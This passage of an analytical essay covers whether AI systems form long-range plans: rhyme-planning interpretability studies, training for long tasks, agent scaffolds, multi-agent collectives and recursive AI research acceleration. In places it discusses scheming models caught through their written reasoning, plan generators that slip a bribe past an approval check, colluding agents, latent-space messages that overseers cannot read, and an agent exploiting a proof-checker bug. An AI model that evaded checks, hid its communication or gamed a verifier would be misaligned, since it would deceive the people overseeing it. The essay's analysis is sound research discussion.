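Language models are closer to the systems people worry about, but their plans are harder to find. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. In an example Anthropic published, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

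The model internally represented "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model ended the line with "green" even though it didn't rhyme. The evidence came from a few examples in a single model that outsiders can't inspect.

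Researchers have since run larger tests on open models, with conflicting results. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which something the model represents now causes it to produce a particular word later, from *backward planning*, in which that representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They measured the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to its activity at a single point near the end of a poem's first line. Without this change, one model completed a couplet about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote of soaring "bathed in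 a golden light".

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same models fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have pointed towards it. The models did about as well on steered lines as on ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

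*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found much less planning in five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model picked "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the internal features that represented the planned word made the models do worse on these cases.

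The same models did little backward planning in couplets. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40 percent of the time, but the words they wrote before the rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did.

Some of the disagreement may arise because models store the rhyme in different places. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. But replacing that activity with activity from a different poem made only Gemma-3-27B switch to the other poem's rhyme, in 63 percent of cases at the most effective layer. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

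A model doesn't need to plan for a word it can look back at. That word was the only place where steering worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, and changing the activity there may change what a model looks up later rather than a plan. That explanation doesn't fit their missing-word test, which removed the first line. Some planning across a few words seems real, but "universal" is too strong because a stricter test on Qwen-3 couplets found little of it.

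These experiments show that a model trained mainly to predict text can prepare for something it hasn't written yet. But a rhyme plan in Ma and Rui's experiment spanned only about eight tokens, and nothing outside the text depended on it. Choosing a rhyme is also much simpler than deciding whose approval a project needs.

Hanna and Ameisen suggested a reason pretraining might produce so little planning. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next word from the correct text so far. If it predicts "a" where the correct word is "an", the text still continues from "an", so poor preparation does little harm to its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

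### Which stage of training teaches long plans?

Outsiders can't see a commercial model's training data, so it is hard for them to tell whether its planning came from pretraining or from a later stage. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training models from scratch in an artificial world. Each task was to make a target item by combining materials according to recipes the model had to learn. Short tasks took one to five steps, middle-length tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more.

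A model trained only on short tasks solved 93 percent of new short tasks in at least one of eight tries. It solved fewer than 1 percent of the middle-length tasks and none of the long ones. It had learned individual steps but couldn't chain them together. Adding 5 percent of the available middle-length examples to its training raised success on those tasks to 52 percent.

Long tasks needed more examples. When trained on all the short and middle-length examples but no long ones, the model solved 2.7 percent of long tasks. It solved 11.5 percent after the researchers added 5 percent of the long examples, and 78.5 percent after they added half. The 5 percent run also did only about half as well on middle-length tasks as the run without long examples, which is odd and a reason to treat single results with caution.

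Models also did better when they first wrote out what materials they needed and what each combination would produce, and then chose an action. This raised the success rate on long tasks by 46 percentage points.

Men and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to models whose earlier training had contained different shares of good plans. They used either GRPO with a reward only at the end, as in the billing example, or *on-policy distillation*, in which a skilled teacher model gives feedback on every token the student generates. The table shows average success over tasks of all lengths for models further trained on long tasks.

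| Planning styles in the earlier training data | Before | After GRPO | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Half good | 26.1% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| One-third good | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

Reward at the end of a task helped when a model had learned a fair mix of good and bad plans, because training could then favour the good ones. It added nothing when the plans were already good. When most were bad, the model succeeded at long tasks too rarely to learn from the reward, but a teacher's feedback still worked. Men and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is good at selecting general ways of planning that a model already has, but poor at teaching it new facts about the task.

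Results from larger models are similar. Singhal and colleagues trained two versions of an Nvidia model identically, except that only one went through mid-training. That version scored 64.5 percent on a benchmark of real software repairs, and the other scored 60.7 percent. Mid-training raised a larger model's score from 11.7 to 15.7 percent on a harder benchmark of long tasks. In an earlier trial, mid-training raised the software repair score by 3.8 points, but by less than one point without the agent transcripts, which were only a small part of the data. The researchers took these measurements before any reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning would have added.

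*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved a Qwen model's reasoning but failed on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, which had taught only the Qwen model to check and correct its own work.

In the billing example, the final reward probably strengthens planning habits that the model already picked up from project histories, demonstrations and other agents' transcripts. Developers choose to include such material, so long-range planning is less likely to surprise them completely. A regulator could ask what share of a model's training data consists of long agent transcripts, but the answer would be only a rough guide, since a small share made a large difference in Men and colleagues' experiment.

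### Reading the plan from outside

Today's models do much of their planning for long tasks in a written chain of thought, which people can read. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have induced models to scheme, or pursue secret goals, and have caught them by reading this text. But the reward for the billing job depends on the tests, so a model can earn it even if its written reasoning isn't what produced the result. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote plausible arguments for those answers.

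Researchers could instead look inside the network, but the successful experiments had advantages that a real case wouldn't offer. Bush and colleagues could guess what a Sokoban plan would contain, and each square of the board matched a place in the network. Nobody has a comparable map for a plan to run a company. Hanna and Ameisen think their method could extend to hidden goals, but they call this kind of monitoring a significant technical challenge. The plans they found in models of up to 14 billion parameters were rudimentary.

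Strategic awareness could develop in the same model without separate training. The text that teaches the billing model about databases also covers who grants access to them, what security logs record and how managers stop a failing project. During reinforcement learning, the model might succeed more often if it asks the right administrator for permission early, and training would then strengthen its use of that knowledge in planning. Training would equally strengthen bypassing the administrator if that worked and the tests didn't penalise it. Each step is plausible, but none of the planning experiments described here tested whether a model plans with an understanding of power. They used box puzzles, chess, invented recipes, software repairs and short pieces of text.

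## Could a planner be assembled from parts that do not plan?

A developer who can't train a single model to run a company might connect several models that each do part of the job. Carlsmith sketched such an arrangement to show that a system can plan even if none of its parts does.

### An automated chief executive

Carlsmith's example has four modules. A *plan generator* writes plans for the company. An *earnings predictor* estimates how each plan would affect long-term earnings, and an *approval predictor* estimates whether a panel of human judges would consider it legal and ethical. A *task splitter* breaks the chosen plan into jobs and assigns them to other systems.

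Suppose the generator proposes closing a factory, buying a rival and bribing a tax inspector. The earnings predictor estimates gains of $10 million, $40 million and $60 million, respectively. The approval predictor rejects the bribe, so the system selects the purchase, and the splitter sends out orders for a valuation, a loan and a draft contract.

No module has the goal of raising earnings. The earnings predictor evaluates any plan it is given, good or ruinous, and the generator only writes plans, which isn't agentic planning by itself. But the whole system meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, because it uses a model of the world to compare actions by their results and then carries out the one that scores best. The system could also be strategically aware, because a good estimate of a rival's worth has to account for market power, and the system's estimate determines what the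 company does.

The connections between the modules matter as much as the modules themselves. Without the splitter, a human director would receive the plan and decide whether to act on it, and the other three modules would be an advisory tool. Carlsmith noted that people could do some of the sub-tasks, including oversight, which might be a useful check, but it is a check only if the person's work can change what the system does. A lawyer who can veto the purchase constrains the plan, whereas a clerk who types in the approved order could be replaced by a machine with no effect on it.

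Such a system can also fail even when every module works as intended. The approval predictor estimates what judges would say about a plan as written. If the generator keeps rewriting plans until one passes, it will tend to find plans whose flaws the judges would overlook, such as one with the bribe listed as a consultant's fee.

### One question, step by step

In practice, one language model often plays all the parts. In the standard scaffold, ReAct, the model repeatedly writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result until it gives an answer. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate scaffold built at Google. It divides the work among a *main agent* that uses the tools, a *meta-thinker* that watches for problems, and a *context manager* that keeps the notes.

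One of their examples is a question about which footballer received a certain pattern of yellow cards across the two halves of matches in a given year. The meta-thinker starts with a rough plan, perhaps to find match records for that year, list the players who fit, and check each card against the referee's report. The context manager turns this plan into a short briefing. The main agent then searches, opens a page, finds that it lists the cards without times, and searches again.

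Meanwhile the meta-thinker reads the growing record. It stays silent unless the main agent is repeating steps without progress, misusing a tool or seems to have finished. If a search was too narrow, the main agent should adjust the search terms and carry on. The meta-thinker should interrupt and call for a new source if a database has permanently stopped working, because trying again won't help.

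After an interruption, the context manager adds to its notes what worked, what failed and what remains uncertain. The main agent starts the next round with a fresh briefing instead of the full history, because the history grows with every step and a model tends to lose track of early instructions when pages of search results follow them. The rounds continue until the meta-thinker stops them or the system reaches a limit. The system then writes the answer from the notes.

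COMPASS isn't a pure case of a planner made from parts that don't plan, since the model writes the initial plan and may do some planning internally. But a single call to the model ends after producing some text. The scaffold makes each action depend on the results of earlier ones and maintains the goal over dozens of steps.

### What the scaffold adds

On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-research questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 16.8 percent correctly with only search and browsing tools. COMPASS, which uses separate agents, raised this to 35.4 percent with the same model. But a single agent reached 29.8 percent when Wan and colleagues gave it tools for reviewing its own reasoning and managing its notes, so most of the gain didn't require separate agents.

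*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, with hypotheses published in advance. One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another had the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh start. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, or by 14 points if they count as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points.

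Among the Claude models, the most capable one gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. But the ReAct loop used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the gap may come from the tools.

The evidence from programming is less favourable to elaborate scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, collects scores on a benchmark of real software repairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23.2 percent in one scaffold and 38.8 percent in another. Published scores for the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent across three scaffolds. More complex scaffolds were not reliably better in the survey. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy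 for models with public weights. In their tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 solved 97.5 percent of tasks in a very simple scaffold, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra solved in OpenAI's own coding product.

Scores that close to 100 percent leave little room for a scaffold to improve them. Developers have also trained recent models heavily on coding, including on records of agents at work, so the models may have learned habits that a scaffold once had to impose. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and listed the division of credit between model and scaffold among the field's most important unsolved measurement problems. A regulator who tests only the model can therefore badly underestimate what a customer could build with it, at least on tasks like web research.

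### Drexler's services

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is the fullest account of advanced AI built from parts. In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services. One of these services develops new ones, so the collection can eventually cover every task without containing any single system that can do everything.

Planning is one of these services. Drexler's example is engineering design, a high-level planning task that divides into distinct subtasks, none of which requires an agent.

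Drexler restated the case in 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that describes intelligence as a resource instead of an entity. Drexler observed that systems with many components had by then become dominant, as expected from the services model. The essay proposes "agency architectures" modelled on how institutions run large projects, such as sending spacecraft to the Moon, without a unified agent controlling the whole. Several AI models propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised systems carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, and monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan.

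The main difference between this arrangement and Carlsmith's automated chief executive is that people choose the plan. The whole system still makes plans and carries them out. Drexler argues that it has no agenda of its own, because a component that must finish a set task on time and within budget has little reason to gather power or resist changes. The safety of the design therefore depends on whether people keep choosing the plan.

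Critics expect competition to take that job away from humans. Carlsmith and Branwen both expected automation to replace humans because they are slower. An integrated agent also has an advantage over a group of services, even a fully automated one, because each handover between services takes time and can lose information.

Drexler argued in 2019 that competition gives little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI. That is plausible for buying a rival company, which takes months anyway, but less so for defending against a cyberattack, where the important choices may have to be made within seconds. The 2026 essay adds that smarter systems improve performance in every role, so an organised group of services benefits from progress in AI too. This shows that the services would keep improving, but not that they would keep up with an integrated agent built from the same technology.

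The components might also work together against their users. Drexler thought such collusion would be easy to disrupt in a system whose competitors, critics and monitors have opposed roles, different training and limited ways to communicate. Cheap scaffolds often lack that diversity. If the planner and its critic are copies of one model, the critic may miss the planner's mistakes because it is prone to the same ones. Drexler also conceded in 2019 that how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among services needed further study.

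### Companies and markets of agents

A planner could arise without anyone designing the whole system. Genewein and colleagues describe how large numbers of human-level AI agents might become superintelligent together, working much like a company, a market or a centrally run organisation.

An automated corporation could be a *group agent*, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that this can result from ordinary voting. Suppose three AI directors vote separately on whether demand is rising and whether a site is safe, and their firm builds a factory if both answers are yes. One director believes both, another believes only that demand is rising, and the third believes only that the site is safe. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the firm builds, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

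In an *agent economy*, prices and auctions coordinate the agents. An agent that needs a legal opinion buys one from whichever agent offers the best terms, and no participant has to understand the economy as a whole. Human markets already work like this, though much more slowly.

Central coordination could work better for AI than it does for people. A human chief executive can't talk to each of 50,000 employees, so companies have layers of managers who summarise and pass on information. An AI executive could communicate with every worker directly. The workers might be copies of the executive, which would make it easier for them to pursue the same goal.

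Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the same idea to an earlier stage, before any single agent matches human ability. They suggest that general intelligence might first appear as a *patchwork* of agents that each fall well short of it. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent receives the request, asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trend, and combines the results.

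Their argument for expecting a patchwork is mainly economic. The best models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and this creates a market for specialist models and for software that sends each job to the right one. Standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol make it easier to connect agents to tools, and other standards connect agents to one another. If connecting agents remains costly, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later.

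It might be unclear when a patchwork AGI first exists. Its abilities could build up gradually, or jump when someone releases better software for dividing up work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Some of the parts might be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it sets the objectives and hires humans only for narrow expert or physical tasks.

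However, a system can have general ability without planning. A market of agents could do almost any job on request without pursuing any goal as a whole, just as a city's tradespeople can build almost anything without sharing a building project. To become an advanced planning system, the patchwork would need some way to choose a goal, compare plans for reaching it and direct its members' work. An AI executive or a group's voting rule could provide this, but prices alone seem much less likely to.

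### Does ability grow with the number of agents?

Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that a collective's ability grows in proportion to its size, or faster. In most experiments with today's much weaker agents, adding agents helps less as the group grows, and sometimes lowers performance.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the others, agents debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave each team about the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table compares the teams' average success with the single agent's on five of the six sets of tasks.

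| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. A team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent. Crafting in Minecraft doesn't divide this way, and even the best team succeeded only 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 56.8 percent for a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting, and it spent much of its budget on messages.

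Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, so that threshold is rough. But it suggests that teams could lose their advantage on a task as individual models get better at it, which supports Drexler's critics, though the large gains in finance support his view.

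Communication is one reason for diminishing returns. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) messages to read in each round, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the amount of text rose with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose and then fell. On logic problems, accuracy fell by about 27 percent when eight copies of Llama-3.1-70B replaced one.

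Another reason is that similar agents make similar mistakes. According to a textbook formula, *N* estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth as much as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent agents, and a thousand are worth just under 2. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more flexible law that developers can fit to a small trial. It estimates how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and whether this number hits a ceiling or keeps growing as the team does.

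Weak models can't make good use of a team either. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared systems of one to seven agents and found that larger systems were more accurate only if the underlying model was good enough, and that performance peaked at an intermediate size. Of the tasks it solved, each system solved fewer than half consistently from one run to the next. This inconsistency would be a serious weakness in a team left in charge of a company.

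*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for agents that do AI research tasks. The score *P*, on a scale from 0 to 100, depends on the number of sub-agents *N* and the time *t*:

*P* = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = α × log(γ*t* + 1) × log(β*N* + 1).

The Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. Once *N* is large, each doubling of the team adds about the same amount to *g*, so going from 50 agents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. The formula also implies that enough agents would reach a perfect score, but this is a property of the form the researchers chose, not a finding.

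These experiments are a poor test of the patchwork idea. Many used copies of one model, and Kim and colleagues gave every team the same tools as the single agent, whereas a patchwork's strength comes from members with different skills and access. Kim and colleagues also deliberately ruled out giving a team a larger budget than the single agent, which a company can do. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical language models can gain from working together. The results do count against the idea that adding more copies is enough to get a much better planner.

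### Who is responsible for the plan?

If a single model makes a harmful plan, investigators know which model to examine. In a patchwork, one agent might misread a revenue figure, another calculate a false trend from it, and a third advise thousands of investors to sell. Different companies might own the three agents, and the second and third would have done what they were supposed to with the information they received. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands" and warn that central oversight of a large network may be impossible.

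The group may also do things that nobody could have predicted by testing its members. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes constructed scenarios, not experiments, in which AI agents trade power on an electricity grid. The agents might follow one another's trades and make prices swing wildly, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. A price swing would not make the grid a planner, because nothing in the system chose the swing for its results. Accidental harm from a group of agents therefore seems considerably more likely than an accidental planner, which would need several parts to fit together in the right way.

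### Would the plan stay readable?

An assembled system has an important advantage for oversight because its plan has to pass between parts, today usually as ordinary text. An inspector could read COMPASS's notes to see what the system has tried and what it plans to do next, without the probes researchers needed for the Sokoban network. Anyone who controls the scaffold can also have a person check what one part sends to another.

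Text is a slow way for neural networks to communicate, though. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each agent has to turn its internal state into words, which the next agent has to process from the beginning. Information is also lost. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) describes how the receiving agent reconstructs a state somewhat different from the sender's, and how these errors can build up over many exchanges until the agents are working towards different goals.

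Researchers have begun to build AI agents that communicate without words. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) introduces a method in which agents send each other the numbers from a network's last layer. Agents trained this way did better than a single agent or agents trained to reason in text, even when the communicating models were different. The paper presents this as a feasibility study. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists six such methods and adds another, which is more efficient because it sends the memory of only one layer.

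A human inspector could not understand these messages without decoding them, which would require the same kind of tools that researchers use to look for plans inside a single model. The assembled system would therefore lose its main advantage.

Training agents together is unlikely by itself to produce readable messages. As *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) explains, agents that learn to communicate through joint reinforcement learning have traditionally exchanged numbers whose meaning they worked out during training. Today's agents write English because their developers pretrained them on human text. If developers train a whole team on its final results, the reward won't depend on whether a person can follow the messages, so the agents could keep using English words while gradually changing what they mean.

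Agents also face some pressure to keep using human language. The same paper describes an experiment in which agents trained to use human descriptions of what they observed worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents that had invented their own signals. This would matter in an open market, where an agent has to deal with unfamiliar agents built by other companies, but much less inside one company's product, where the developer controls every part and can train them all together. A patchwork spread across many firms might therefore stay readable for longer than an automated chief executive sold as a single package, although responsibility for the patchwork would be harder to assign.

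## Could AI systems that do AI research bring it about, and how fast?

AI systems now do a growing share of the research needed to train or assemble a planner. This could set off recursive improvement, in which each advance in AI speeds up the next. AI was already improving quickly before this feedback mattered much.

### Growth without feedback

*Effective compute* combines the computing power developers have with how efficiently their algorithms use it. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, a company's effective compute doubles even if the company buys no more chips.

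To estimate how fast effective compute grows, Genewein and colleagues multiplied three long-running trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms improve so that reaching a given level of performance takes about a third of the computation. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

They rounded this down to 10 to be conservative. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

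The estimate of 3 comes from image recognition, where researchers tracked the computation needed to match a famous 2012 network. A newer estimate for modern models is about 6, which would double the yearly total to 22.5. Compounded over five years, the higher total would be 32 times the lower one.

Effective compute is an input and doesn't measure what AI systems can do. If each step up in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces steady progress of one step a year. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues considered both possible, along with anything in between. We also can't tell from the estimate how many tenfold increases separate a model that can finish a three-day job from one that can run a company.

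Growth in effective compute makes existing abilities cheaper. Better hardware and algorithms alone cut the cost of a fixed AI workload to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A company could therefore run far more AI researchers for the same money, even if they never got any better.

### Three ways AI can improve AI

Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms of recursive improvement. The most familiar is better *code and designs*, where an AI system can write a more efficient training program, propose a new network architecture or improve the layout of a chip. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose and refine programs, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, which neural networks do constantly, and has improved circuits in production chips. Genewein and colleagues compare this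 mechanism to genetic evolution, except that AI systems can change their "genes" quickly.

AI systems also produce *reusable data*, such as proofs, software tools and worked solutions. Later systems can use these instead of repeating the work, and developers can train the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by training on data it had generated itself, without any change to its design. It used search to find better moves than its network would have picked alone, then trained the network on the results.

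This mechanism could easily produce better planners, because records of agents finishing long jobs are this kind of data. In Men and colleagues' artificial world, a small share of middle-length examples made a model far better at such tasks. A company whose agents complete thousands of three-day jobs could use the records to train agents for longer ones. It might do so only because customers want longer jobs done.

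The third mechanism is *division of labour*. Specialists get more done with the same resources, and a group can use what it saves to add members and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while also hunting and farming for food. But the specialists in today's AI teams are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and such teams often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. Of the three mechanisms, this one has the least evidence so far.

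### When does the loop speed up?

Better AI does more research, but each improvement takes more research to find than the last, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Davidson and co-authors (2026) developed a detailed economic model of when automating AI research would produce explosive growth. A much simpler model with invented numbers can show the main idea.

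Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company buys no more chips. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency takes *d* times as much work as the one before. Each doubling then takes *d*/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the results for three values of *d* are:

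| *d* | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time until software is 32 times as efficient | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | About 3 years | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | Exponential |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | About 13 years | Slowing |

Economists often measure the same thing with a different number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1. The three rows correspond to an *r* of about 1.7, 1 and 0.6.

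In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 48 months. This is called *hyperbolic* growth, and "singularity" originally meant the point where the formula reaches infinity. No real system reaches that point. Genewein and colleagues expect limits of some kind to bend the curve into an S-shape long before then, but they don't know when those limits would start to affect AI research.

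*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The model shows why people who agree about almost everything else can disagree about the speed of takeoff. Changing *d* from 1.5 to 3 raises its estimate from three years to thirteen, and researchers can't directly measure *d* for research that AI hasn't done yet.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, Amdahl's law limits the gain, as it did for Branwen's trading firm. But the loop can start well before people stop doing research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

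### What could hold it back?

Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose output depends equally on the two, in proportion to √(labour × compute). Doubling the labour on a fixed set of chips then multiplies output by only √2, or about 1.41. In the top row of the table, each doubling would take 1.5/1.41, or about 1.06, times as long as the one before, so growth would slow slightly instead of exploding.

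More efficient software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers need fewer experiments. But larger models tend to require larger experiments, and a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the results.

*Hardware* responds more slowly still, because AI can't speed up building a chip factory as much as it can speed up programming. This limits any loop that depends on new chips. A "software-only intelligence explosion", the case in the table above, would still be possible, because in that case software keeps improving itself on existing chips.

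*Diminishing returns* have long been seen in other fields. Keeping computer chips improving at the same pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues replied that, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. They acknowledged that this estimate is slightly too fast because the tenfold figure includes growth in spending. With constant spending, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the increase would take nearly two years, which is still far less time than it takes to train people.

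This reply is weaker where it assumes that 18 AI researchers do 18 times the work of one. If they are copies of one model, many will probably have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, as happened in the experiments with teams of agents.

*Data* could also run short. By one estimate, developers will use up the supply of high-quality human text this decade, and models trained naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of chess determine who has won. Automatic tests provide a similar check for much of programming. Running a company has no such test, so on these arguments I'd expect the data loop to work best for tasks whose answers a machine can check.

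Even those checks can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A research loop that relied on that checker would have recorded the trivial proofs as rapid progress.

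### What Anthropic's data show

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October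 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the main cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

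Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most important finding for the growth model, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

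Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was lower than METR's, although a company preparing to sell shares might want investors to think its research is speeding up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic published a document in August saying that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. A confidential version of that document gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

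Doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling what researchers achieve. Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Algorithms are only one source of effective compute, so if hardware keeps to its old pace, they have to improve more than twice as fast. In Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute normally grows 11.25-fold a year, with a factor of 3.75 from hardware and spending and a factor of 3 from algorithms. At double speed it would grow by 11.25², or about 127-fold. Hardware and spending would still contribute 3.75, so algorithms would have to contribute nearly 34. That is about 3.2 times the old rate of improvement, because 3^3.2 is about 34. Cotra's own assumptions gave 2.5 to 3 times, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the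 speed-up are uncertain.

She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the square-root formula above. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast by adding only labour would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. When research speeds up, new discoveries also become harder to find sooner, so Cotra estimated that labour would need to increase perhaps tenfold by late 2026.

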